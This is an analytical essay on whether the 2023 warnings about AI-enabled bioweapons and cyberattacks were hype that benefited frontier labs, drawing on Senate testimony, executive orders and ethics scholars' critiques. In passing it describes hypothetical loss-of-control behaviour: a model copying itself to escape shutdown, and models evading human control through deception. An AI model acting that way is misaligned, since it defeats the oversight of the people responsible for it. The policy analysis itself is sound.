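# Were the 2023 warnings about AI-made weapons hype that served the leading labs?

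## What was warned about in 2023, and by whom

In 2023 the heads of several artificial intelligence companies, along with researchers who study the dangers of AI, told governments that the technology might soon help people make biological weapons or carry out major cyberattacks. Some added that AI could one day threaten humanity's survival. Public interest was intense after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. The US Senate held hearings, the White House negotiated promises from the companies, and the British government called an international summit. A number of journalists and many scholars of AI ethics, who study harms such as biased software and mass surveillance, thought the warnings were inflated and suspected that the companies stood to gain from them.

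### The terms of the debate

Participants often conflated misuse, loss of control and extinction. Misuse is harm that people do by deliberately using an AI system as a tool, as when a terrorist asks a chatbot how to grow a pathogen. Loss of control is harm that an AI system does by acting against the wishes of the people responsible for it, for example if a model copied itself onto outside computers to escape a shutdown. Extinction is an outcome that either could in principle cause, so a warning about extinction may not specify which of the two the speaker fears.

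Present harms are the damage that AI systems already do, such as a false face-recognition match that leads police to arrest the wrong person. In July 2023, Senator Josh Hawley submitted to the Senate a newspaper article about another example, the "heavy toll" that cleaning up ChatGPT took on human workers (U.S. Senate, *Oversight of A.I*, 2024).

A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. In mid-2023 that meant GPT-4. OpenAI ran GPT-4 on computers it controlled, so it could watch for abuse and cut off users. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and then run and modify the model. Meta, the owner of Facebook, released Llama 2 this way in July 2023. Once the parameters are public, the developer cannot recall them, and users can train away the model's refusals.

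The most disputed AI policy of 2023 was licensing, which would require companies to get government permission before building or releasing certain models. People usually compared it to nuclear power, since building a reactor in the United States requires a licence from a federal commission.

### From the pause letter to the White House commitments

The first big public warning of the year did not cover weapons. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). In this open letter, the signatories asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They worried about propaganda, the automation of jobs, and "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". They wanted new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters,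 and liability for harm. The closest the letter comes to biology is a footnote listing technologies that society has held back, including gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter a pathogen in ways that may make it more dangerous. The letter was therefore mainly a warning about loss of control and extinction, though it also covered some present harms. It drew 31,810 signatures. Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru, two scholars whose paper is the first in the letter's list of references, publicly rejected it.

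Biological weapons came up briefly when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May. His written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), proposed "licensing or registration requirements" for models above a capability threshold. Senators then pressed him on what the threshold should be (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 118-037*). Answering Senator Jon Ossoff off the cuff, Altman suggested a model that can manipulate what people do or believe, and one that "could help create novel biological agents". He gave Senator John Kennedy a loss-of-control example, a model able to copy itself and escape "into the wild". His testimony covered both misuse and loss of control, though much of the questioning concerned elections, copyright, jobs and children.

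Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that licensing was "not for what these models are capable of today" but for when the field approached artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as capable as people in all areas. He also said the rules should not hold back start-ups, open-source projects or academic researchers. When Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether AI tools should need a licence, as nuclear plants do, Altman agreed at once. Christina Montgomery of IBM did not want a new agency and preferred to regulate particular uses of AI.

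Two remarks from that hearing bear on the later suspicion about motives. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies coming to the Senate to plead for regulation. Senator Cory Booker asked whether Altman worried about the concentration of power in a few firms. Altman replied that only a small number of companies would be able to build the most advanced models, which had both benefits and dangers, and that a smaller number would be easier to watch. Defenders of licensing can read that answer as realism about who needs oversight, while critics can read it as the head of a leading lab telling Congress that having few competitors would be good.

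Two weeks later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement. It called for the world to make preventing human extinction by AI "a global priority", as it does with pandemics and nuclear war. In the preamble to the *Statement on AI Risk*, the organisers explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they kept the text short in the hope of opening up discussion. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists. Nobody from Meta's leadership signed.

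The sentence does not describe how extinction would come about. Pandemics appear in it as a comparison for how serious the risk is, not as something AI might cause. In the press release, Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, listed "malicious use" alongside misinformation as an immediate risk, which he distinguished from the danger that future AI might pose to human existence.

By July biology and hacking had become the main concerns. On 21 July seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made promises that the White House published as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). They agreed to have their systems tested before release, partly by independent experts, and the fact sheet gives biosecurity and cybersecurity as the leading examples of what the testing should guard against. The companies also promised to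 protect unreleased model weights from theft, develop ways to mark AI-generated content, and prioritize research on bias, discrimination and privacy. The fuller wording of the testing promise, which the law firm WilmerHale quoted in *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023), covers "misuse, societal risks, and national security concerns". Extinction was no longer mentioned, but loss of control still was. The news report *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other tech firms agree to AI safeguards* mentions tests for systems that might make copies of themselves.

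These promises had little immediate effect. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, noted that the White House had clarified that where the commitments named particular systems, they meant models more powerful than "the current industry frontier", so those clauses did not cover products already on sale (CNAS, 2023). Four days after the commitments were announced, Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee that had heard Altman, called them "unspecific and unenforceable" as he opened the hearing at which Amodei spoke.

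### Amodei's testimony of 25 July

Dario Amodei is a co-founder and the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) became the best-known warning about AI and biological weapons, and much of the later argument is about what he predicted. In it, he sorted the risks of AI by when they might arise.

| Period | Risks that Amodei placed there |
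|---|---|
| Short term: present already, or imminent | Privacy, copyright, bias, factual errors, misinformation and propaganda |
| Medium term: two to three years away | Misuse for large-scale destruction, above all through biology; shifts in the balance of power between nations |
| Long term: as systems gain autonomy | Trouble controlling AI systems, up to a threat to humanity as a whole |

He asked the senators to focus most on the medium term. He called the long-term dangers "at least potentially real" but hard to make policy for, and thought that work on nearer risks would be good practice for dealing with them. He noted that effects on employment did not fit neatly into any one period.

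Amodei's evidence was a six-month study that Anthropic had conducted with biosecurity experts. He explained that some steps in using biology to do harm require knowledge that nobody can find on Google or in textbooks, and that this need for expertise stops most people. The study found that the AI systems of the day could supply some of these steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". Amodei called this "the first, nascent signs of risk". He did not tell the Senate that an existing chatbot could guide a novice to a weapon. Jared Kaplan, another co-founder of Anthropic, similarly wrote in a statement to Senate leader Chuck Schumer that the systems then available posed no "imminent concern".

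Amodei extrapolated from the systems of 2023 to those Anthropic expected in two to three years. He saw a "substantial risk" that, "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place", AI would "fill in all the missing pieces" and give many more people the technical means for a large-scale biological attack. That period ended between July 2025 and July 2026, so the forecast can now be checked against events.

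Amodei based his extrapolation on three trends that multiply together. The number of chips used to train a leading model was growing two to five times a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and the efficiency of the algorithms was doubling every year. Combined, the low figures give growth of a little under six times a year and the high figures give twenty. That comes to about 32 times over two years at the low rate and 8,000 times over three years at the high rate. This range is enormous, and it covers only what goes into a model. Anthropic and its advisers used their own judgement to get from those inputs to skill at a particular laboratory task. Amodei gave the findings "at a very coarse level of detail" and offered senators private briefings, which is defensible for research on weapons but left the public to take the study on trust.

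Amodei left out his condition about guardrails when he read a shorter statement aloud. In that version, recorded by Hendrix (2023) in *Transcript*, the sentence about the missing pieces continues directly to "enabling many more actors to carry out large scale biological attacks", with no "if". Blumenthal had gone further in his opening remarks, saying that some of the witnesses put the most severe biological dangers two years away and that the time "may be shorter". A Reuters report, published by The Star as *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023), did keep one important qualification, Amodei's view that AI could not yet help to build a biological weapon. The written version is noticeably more careful than what the senators heard and repeated, so anyone asking whether the warnings exaggerated has to choose which version to judge.

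Amodei made three requests. First, he wanted the government to secure the AI supply chain, from the machines that make chips to the trained models on companies' servers, and to hold firms like his own to strict cybersecurity standards. Second, he wanted compulsory tests of new models during training and before release, giving priority to biology, hacking and radiological materials but also allowing for tests of bias, privacy and the ability to escape control. Third, he wanted public money for the science of measuring what AI systems can do, led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. A rule that a model must pass set tests before release comes close to a licence, although he did not use that word in these requests. Amodei accepted that strict standards might slow AI development substantially. He also said that powerful open-source models, if they became available,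 could give bad actors a way round the precautions of careful companies.

Amodei noted that Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, a research institute with long ties to the US military, had mentioned similar concerns to the Senate on 8 March, two weeks before the pause letter. The other witnesses on 25 July discussed risks besides weapons as well. Bengio told the senators that severe harm could come from malicious users or from a system whose goals diverged from human ones, and he listed discrimination among the immediate risks.

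### Anthrax, an executive order and a summit

The debate over open-weight models intensified in September, when Schumer gathered about two dozen technology leaders for a private forum with most of the Senate. In an exchange that concerned only misuse, Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that criticises the technology industry, said that his engineers had prompted Llama 2 until it gave them a detailed guide to making anthrax as a weapon. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, answered that anyone could find such a guide on YouTube. Harris denied this and said that the model's level of detail was new in any case.

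It was also a dispute about uplift, the researchers' term for how much better people do a task with an AI model than with other resources, usually the internet alone. Harris's demonstration could not settle it, because a chatbot can produce instructions that look alarming but do not work, and the senators present recalled that the meeting moved on to the next speaker without much probing. Amodei's testimony gives a reason for doubt, because only two months before, Anthropic had found its own, more capable models unreliable at the difficult steps. Zuckerberg's reply does not settle it either. Even if every fact is online, a model that collects the right ones and answers follow-up questions may save a would-be attacker a good deal of work.

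President Joe Biden signed executive order 14110 on 30 October. The Federal Register published it as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It set out eight principles for federal policy. The first concerned safety and security, and listed biotechnology, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure among the most pressing matters. Four others covered workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy, and the one on workers endorsed collective bargaining.

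The order also turned the year's warnings into a legal definition. A "dual-use foundation model" is a large, broadly trained model that performs well, or could easily be made to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The definition gives three examples:

- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, known together as CBRN;
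- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically;
- evading human control "through means of deception or obfuscation".

Two of the examples involved misuse, and the third involved loss of control. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to a note in the U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. A later order that month, printed in the Federal Register (2025), directed officials to review every action that agencies had taken under the revoked one.

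Ministers and company leaders met at Bletchley Park, north of London, on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration there. The signatories recognised that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm through deliberate misuse or unintended failures of control, and expressed particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology. A pause letter published little more than seven months earlier had not mentioned AI-made weapons, but misuse was now firmly established in international diplomacy alongside loss of control.

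### The charge against the warnings

The critics make three charges, often together, but each needs different evidence. The first is that the companies and their allies exaggerated what AI could do, or soon would do, for a person who wanted to build a weapon or break into a computer network. The second is regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators come to serve the industry they should restrain. On this view, licences and costly tests would suit the few companies that already build frontier models, and would burden start-ups and open-weight developers. The third is that the warnings were a distraction. On the day of the extinction statement, as Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Bender wrote that "AI bros" were pointing at a monster to draw attention away from their own practices, including data theft and the scaling of biases.

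Any of these accusations could be true without the others. A company can profit from an accurate warning. An exaggerated warning can fail to produce any rule that helps the company behind it, and a sincere, well-founded one can still take hearing time away from wrongful arrests or the treatment of data workers. Evidence about motive is of little use in judging whether a chatbot can help someone grow a pathogen.

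The warnings may also have affected who supported AI regulation, which is a separate question from whether they were hype. Safety advocates, who were most worried about catastrophe from advanced AI, needed support to get any rules passed. Civil-rights groups and trade unions wanted AI companies under control mostly because of present harms, and talk of bioweapons may have put them off. The same talk may have got the attention of national-security officials who would have ignored a letter about nonhuman minds. Not every politician saw a need to choose between these concerns. At the July hearing, Hawley gave his priorities for AI legislation as "workers, kids, consumers, and national security".

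## The AI ethics scholars' case against the warnings

AI ethics scholars objected to the warnings before they said much about biological weapons. At the end of March 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell published a reply to the pause letter, which had come out days earlier. The letter had cited their 2021 paper "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", whose title compares language models to parrots that string likely words together without knowing what they mean. The four agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to help people tell real media from synthetic, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*.

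The Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded, published the reply, *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. The statement criticised hopeful forecasts as much as frightening ones. It argued that both inflate what the software can do and encourage people to imagine a mind behind the text, so users trust the output too readily and lose sight of the company responsible for it. It called for regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices.

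### The argument step by step

*AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (Bender and Hanna, 2023) is the fullest short version of the case. Alex Hanna is DAIR's director of research. The article appeared online on 12 August 2023, eighteen days after Amodei's Senate testimony about biology. Scientific American printed a revised text in February 2024 under the title "Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction".

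Other critics filled in parts of the argument that Bender and Hanna only touched on. None of them set it out in exactly this form, but together their texts support the following version:

1. A company that warns of its product's terrifying power is also advertising that power.
2. The evidence for the power comes largely from the companies, in a form that outsiders cannot check.
3. A danger that lies in the future asks little of companies today, and nobody can disprove it.
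4. Lawmakers have limited attention. While they spend it on that danger, harms to people with little influence go unaddressed.

Conclusion: lawmakers should discount the warnings and start with the harms that independent researchers have already found.

The argument that the warnings served as advertising depends on a low estimate of what the technology can do. In *Written Testimony of Emily M. Bender* (2023), Bender told two House subcommittees in October that ChatGPT's only task is to produce a likely next word, again and again, and that users supply the meaning. She compared it to the Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives stock answers, so that people soon learn to ask it only questions the answers will fit. If that is all the technology does, a chief executive who tells senators that it might escape human control is overstating its abilities. Deborah Raji, a researcher at the University of California,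 Berkeley, attended the private Senate forum where Harris and Zuckerberg argued about anthrax. She also said, in MIT Technology Review's *An inside look at Congress's first AI regulation forum* (2023), that the chief executives there had overhyped what AI could do.

This part of the case has aged worst. Models have become far more capable than the Magic 8 Ball comparison suggests, and some critics of extinction talk did not accept it even at the time. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, granted that models arguably had "a form of intelligence and understanding of the world". The comparison was never a good guide to misuse. A printed manual understands nothing, yet it can teach someone to make a bomb. Whether a chatbot helps an attacker depends on whether its answers are correct and usable, which has to be tested by experiment, whatever one's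 theory of meaning.

The complaint about evidence is stronger. Bender and Hanna wrote that much of the research from corporate labs is impossible to reproduce and "hides behind trade secrecy". Their examples included a paper in which Microsoft researchers reported "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4, and OpenAI's claim that its systems could solve problems absent from their training data. Outsiders could not test OpenAI's claim without knowing what the training data contained, and OpenAI would not describe it.

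Neither example concerns weapons, but the objection applies equally to Anthropic's biology study, even though Anthropic had a better reason for secrecy. Outsiders in 2023 therefore had little basis for confidence that the study's finding was true or false, which was a good argument for independent tests.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Ever-Receding Horizon of the Future*, a 2023 essay on the policy site Tech Policy Press, makes the argument about future dangers most clearly. It argues that a threat which has not quite arrived creates urgency and that nobody can refute it. Its example is Sam Altman, who signed the extinction statement at about the time he suggested that the European Union's planned AI law might force OpenAI to leave Europe. That law dealt with copyright, privacy and the use of AI in policing, where rules would bind products already on sale.

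In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued that if the signatories thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the industry leaders among them should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments. If the signatories thought the danger was further off, as the three suspected, more urgent risks should come first.

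Some of this criticism does not apply to Amodei's forecast about biology, because he named a particular ability and a deadline, so events could prove him wrong. The question that Lazar and colleagues put to the signatories applies more to him, because he too was warning about systems his own company was racing to build.

### Whose harms counted

The argument about attention is partly practical. Richards and colleagues pointed out that governments pass only so many laws a year and researchers have limited time, so treating extinction as a global priority must take effort away from something else. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who co-wrote the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, feared that Congress would act on AI only once. In Politico's October 2023 article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, he called the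 focus on cataclysm "speculative science fiction" that bordered on "fearmongering". He also wanted to know what the claims were based on, how likely they were to come true and how certain anyone was.

Other critics cared most about who gets to decide which dangers are serious. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn that AI might surpass people and learn to destroy them. On CNN he said Gebru's concerns were less "existentially serious" than his own. Meredith Whittaker, a former Google employee and president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, answered him in Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*.

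Whittaker was stunned that anyone would refuse to call harms to Black people, women, disabled people and workers in insecure jobs "existential". She said these harms do not threaten the existence of wealthy men in the industry. She compared the fear of superintelligent machines to ghost stories that children tell until they frighten themselves, and she thought this fear drew attention away from the handful of corporations that control the technology. She also had a personal grievance, because she could not remember Hinton supporting colleagues who had risked their jobs at Google to raise concerns about AI. According to the magazine, Google fired Gebru in 2020 because she refused to withdraw a paper about AI's harms to marginalised people.

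Mitchell, who had also worked on AI ethics at Google, told Reuters that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). Gebru and other digital-rights advocates later complained in an open letter that technology executives and their publicists had defined the risks of AI for too long, while the harms fell on the signers' own communities. The advocacy group Free Press publicised the letter in *Digital-Justice and Human-Rights Experts from Across the Globe Raise Concerns*.

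Sarah Myers West is the managing director of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI and the power of the companies behind it. In the institute's *Big Tech Moves Fast. DC Doesn't*, she warned that fear-mongering about the future could distract from what governments can do now. In comments that the institute republished, she also said that executives were feeding the idea that AI is too difficult for Congress. She called this "a convenient narrative" because it moves accountability from elected officials to the industry.

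Some in this camp thought that lawmakers could address both present harms and future risks. Alondra Nelson, who had left the Biden administration in February 2023, promoted a statement about AI harms that Gebru and other researchers signed. According to VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*, Nelson also endorsed a working group's view that present harms and uncertain future hazards both deserved urgent attention.

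### The harms they named

Bender and Hanna opened with wrongful arrests, expanding surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography, then turned to discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care, to hate speech and misinformation in languages other than English, and to management software that subjects workers to wage theft. Much of their case concerned labour. Companies had trained models on the work of artists and writers without paying them, and gig workers and contractors did the repetitive, often traumatic labelling that keeps toxic output away from users. Employers were laying people off and rehiring them at lower pay to correct AI output. Bender and Hanna linked this to the Hollywood strikes of 2023.

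In her testimony, Bender added the systems' carbon emissions and water use, and the weakening of public services when agencies use software to reduce support. Her references included an investigation of biased risk scores in criminal sentencing and news reports about Kenyan workers who had dealt with abusive content for ChatGPT. Haven (2023), executive director of the research institute Data & Society, gave the Senate a similar list in December in *Written Statement of Janet Haven*. It included racial bias in medical treatment and arbitrary decisions about social and medical benefits.

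These claims are specific and have published evidence behind them, while no one outside Anthropic could point to such evidence for the biology study. They also lead to a different kind of law. Bender wanted companies to disclose when they use automation and what data they train on. She also wanted clear accountability for each system's output and recourse for people harmed by it. Licensing the most advanced models would do little for a man arrested because of a mistaken face match, since face-recognition software need not be a frontier model.

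Critics also distrusted licensing itself. Raji told Politico that only some companies would be able to comply, so licensing would entrench existing monopolies. Lazar and colleagues were wary of people who wanted both to profit from bringing fire to the public and to "be trusted as the firefighters".

### Extinction talk and weapons talk

Most ethics scholars who criticized AI warnings in 2023 were attacking predictions of human extinction or of a machine that turns on its makers. Some of them thought that harm by malicious people was the more realistic danger. Their writing therefore gives only limited support to the common account that ethics scholars dismissed the bioweapons warnings as hype.

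| Critics | Main target | Weapons and malicious use |
|---|---|---|
| Lazar and colleagues | Extinction by rogue AI | Harm by a "rogue human" with AI's help is far likelier, and sooner |
| Richards and colleagues | Extinction by superintelligent AI | Mass death through misuse is "a real possibility"; military misuse and cybersecurity are among the neglected risks |
| Bender and Hanna in Scientific American | Extinction and all-powerful machines | No mention of biological weapons |
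| Bender to the House | Malevolent, autonomous machines | No mention of biological weapons |
| Whittaker in Fast Company | Conscious or superintelligent AI | Had organised against Google's work on military drones |
| Haven to the Senate | Uncontrollable AI, and a machine that attacks infrastructure | Tests for bioweapons abilities have already proved useful |

Some of the arguments in these texts are weaker against warnings about weapons than against warnings about extinction. Richards and colleagues objected to a calculation that multiplies the probability of an outcome by the harm it would do. Anyone who treats the harm of extinction as infinite gets an infinite result for every probability above zero, so extinction outranks all other problems however unlikely it is. They compared this to Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is rational because the penalty for wrongly disbelieving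 is infinite. An epidemic that a terrorist starts with a chatbot's help would do terrible but finite harm, so its rank among other problems depends on how probable it is, which researchers can study.

Bender's charge of "deflection" does not fit warnings about misuse well either. She meant that talk of malevolent machines treats the technology as the source of danger and hides the choices people make. Warnings about misuse are about those choices. They focus first on a terrorist rather than a company, but they quickly raise the question of what the company released and with what safeguards.

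Although Haven was one of the critics, her views on testing and training data were close to Amodei's. She told senators that no empirical evidence justified focusing mainly on hypothetical scenarios such as a superintelligence beyond human control. But she also said that researchers had learned what a model could do by testing whether it could create new poisons and bioweapons, and she used this to argue for compulsory testing. She wanted companies to disclose their training data, partly so that developers could remove material that might yield plans for chemical weapons.

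The critics also did not always separate warnings about extinction from warnings about weapons. In the printed version of their article, Bender and Hanna dismissed the White House commitments of July 2023 as "toothless" and as hinting at apocalyptic threats instead of real ones. But those commitments dealt first with biosecurity and cybersecurity, so this attack on talk of extinction also dismissed concerns about weapons, without any argument about weapons. The extinction statement was vague, which had made the two easy to confuse.

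Most of these texts are not evidence that AI would be useless to a bioterrorist, because their authors did not examine that question. Some authors did mention misuse, but that does not mean they endorsed Amodei's timetable. Lazar and colleagues said that a rogue human was a more likely danger than a rogue AI, but both could still be unlikely in the near future. The scholars' suspicion of interested parties, their complaint about evidence that nobody can check, and their worry about lost attention do apply to the weapons warnings.

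### Raji's comparison with Google

Raji attacked the weapons claim itself. In *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, in late December 2023, the Politico reporter Brendan Bordelon described her anger at a study suggesting that language models could greatly speed up bioweapons development. Open Philanthropy, a large donor to work on catastrophic risks, had funded the researchers. Raji said anyone who looked into the research for a minute would see that it was all "stuff that you can literally Google and find online". She saw nothing exceptional in getting the same material from a language model.

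Raji was claiming both that the information is already public and that it makes no difference whether a person gets it from a chatbot or from Google. Readers can check the first claim with a search engine. The second is a claim about uplift, and testing it means comparing how a group with a model and the internet does against a group with only the internet. Raji did not cite such a comparison.

The people she was criticising may not have had one either. Bordelon did not name the study. But a co-author of one 2023 paper on the subject answered similar criticism in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Will releasing the weights of large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?*. The co-author thought it likely that models such as Llama 2 already gave would-be attackers more help than search engines did, but was quite uncertain, because the models could also mislead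 users and invent key details. A controlled study could help settle the matter. The co-author wrote that the paper's real concern was what future models would be able to do.

In July, Amodei had told senators that Google could not supply all the knowledge an attacker would need, according to the *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing*. That is nearly the opposite of what Raji said, but the two statements may not conflict, since they probably concern different research. Raji was talking about a study whose contents a reader could look up, while Anthropic had not published its own. If Amodei was right about the hard steps, a study that covered only the easy ones would still fit Raji's description.

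Her objection is strong against anyone who said in 2023 that chatbots were already making bioweapons easier to build. It puts the burden of proof on the people who wanted new rules, and they had not publicly met it. The objection is much weaker against a forecast, because a model that only repeats what is online this year may do more in two years.

Two biosecurity researchers went further than Raji, telling Bordelon they had seen little or no evidence that current or future models would significantly raise the risk. They understandably asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation from groups that fund their organisations, but this leaves readers unable to judge their reasons. Critics likewise complained that they could not judge the companies' reasons. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, replied in the same article that data about catastrophes is always scarce because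 they have not happened yet, and that this does not make worrying about them unfounded.

### After 2023

The argument became milder when it moved into peer-reviewed journals. In *AI and the falling sky* (*Journal of Medical Ethics*, 2024), Jecker, Atuire and colleagues argued that AI companies have a conflict of interest when they lead debates on ethics, because they profit from the technology. They also worried that people give extinction too much weight because it makes good headlines. But they still proposed taking extinction risk seriously alongside other urgent concerns, and described ordinary ways to reduce it, such as building safety into systems early and preparing for crises.

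Bender and Hanna took the harder line and turned the charge of hype into a book, *The AI Con: How to Fight Big Tech's Hype and Create the Future We Want* (2025). The subtitle covers much more than doomsday predictions. In their article, they had already objected to promises that chatbots could make up for shortages of teachers, health care and legal aid.

The AI Now Institute increasingly emphasized power. In *A Roadmap for Action* (2025), it urged its allies to make AI a fight about power rather than progress, and suggested that Donald Trump's appeal to working-class voters might be his administration's weak point. People connected with the institute also addressed weapons and hacking directly. West and Whittaker wrote with Heidy Khlaaf, an AI safety engineer, about the military use of commercial AI models, and Khlaaf later questioned Anthropic's account of how well its Mythos model could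 hack.

The field also began to research biological weapons. In 2023 its usual response to such warnings had been that they were a distraction, but *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2025) treated one of them as a research question. Peppin, Reuel and eleven colleagues presented the paper at the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, a leading venue for research on AI ethics.

The complaint about who defined the risks also gained some support. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed the 2023 and 2024 hearings of the Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, where Altman and Amodei had testified, and found that participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. This supports the critics' view that companies had the largest part in telling Congress what AI was and what it might do, but it does not show whether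 what they said was accurate.

By then, people the scholars would not have chosen as allies were making the same charge. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, complained on a podcast that Amodei's old claim that AI would create bioweapons had never come true, according to The Daily Beast's *Biden Staffers Find Powerful New Home to Keep Up Fight Against Trump*. Gebru and Bender had called the warnings hype while asking for stricter rules on AI companies, whereas Sacks worked for a president who had revoked Biden's order on AI. The claim as reported also differs from Amodei's written forecast, which concerned the means to carry out an attack and depended on a lack of safeguards, so the absence of an attack does less to refute it.

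## What journalists reported about money and staff in Washington

AI ethics scholars suspected that people who stood to gain had shaped the warnings. In late 2023, Brendan Bordelon of Politico reported on who was paying some of the people taking those warnings to Congress and the White House. His October article traced funding for AI staff in Senate offices and federal agencies to one donor, Open Philanthropy. A mid-December article described how the RAND Corporation had helped with Biden's executive order. His article at the end of December covered the dispute over bioweapons research, in which Raji had taken part.

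Open Philanthropy gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz has publicly identified with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. Many of the movement's members and funders prioritize catastrophic risks from AI and pandemics. The foundation renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026).

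### Fellows in Senate offices and agencies

By October 2023 Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, summarised Bordelon's reporting on where they worked. Schumer's chief partners on AI legislation, Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related subject. Blumenthal, a leading member of the committee that had just produced a plan for AI licensing, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Others worked at the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security, and for two congressional committees involved in writing AI rules.

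The foundation's records confirm some of this. In January 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended $2,869,940 for a first class of fifteen fellows in AI and biosecurity policy. Two worked in Congress, one of them for Heinrich. Three worked in federal agencies and the other ten at think tanks and non-profits, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group. Lazzaro wrote that the foundation was wielding influence "covertly", but it published each fellow's name and host. Applications had closed in September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. The foundation therefore did not set up the programme to win the arguments of 2023, although it had people in place when those arguments began.

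The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a new non-profit, took over the fellowship after the first class. Critics told Bordelon that the network was steering Washington towards long-term risks and away from rules that would restrict AI companies now. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's executive director, responded in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that Horizon takes no policy positions, that fellows and their hosts decide what the fellows work on, and that Horizon refuses money from donors who want a particular policy outcome. Horizon trains the fellows for about ten weeks and pays them for a year or two once an office has agreed to take them. Zwetsloot mentioned that fellows had worked on checking AI tools for fairness. One fellow had helped run a federal programme that gave out free COVID tests.

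Zwetsloot ran the programme from the start and described the relationship with Open Philanthropy as hands-off. But the advertisement for the first class shows that Open Philanthropy wanted people with an interest in, or knowledge of, the "long-term societal impacts" of AI and biotechnology. It told them that fellows in Congress would help to draft legislation, and it offered to introduce them to hiring managers, though a host still had to accept each applicant. Nobody had to hold a particular view on licensing or bioweapons, and Horizon later said that it does not screen applicants for ideology, which may well be true. But a donor can still affect what a Senate office pays attention to by choosing people for their interests.

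That later reply appeared in the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, which counted nine placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Horizon also told the newspaper that its "many donors" span the ideological spectrum. This is difficult to check from public tax filings. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists grants totalling about $30 million between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, gave $11.8 million (39 per cent). Another 59 per cent came through donor-advised funds, charitable accounts that let people direct gifts without being named in such filings, so Horizon may have dozens of large donors or only a handful.

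Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told the Washington Examiner that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress", and called this a conflict of interest. He was right that a donor with views on AI policy was paying people who worked on AI policy. But the records don't establish that these people were the industry's staff, because the money came from a foundation and from donors not named in the filings. None of the reporting shows OpenAI or Anthropic choosing a fellow or telling one what to write.

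### The donor's ties to the labs

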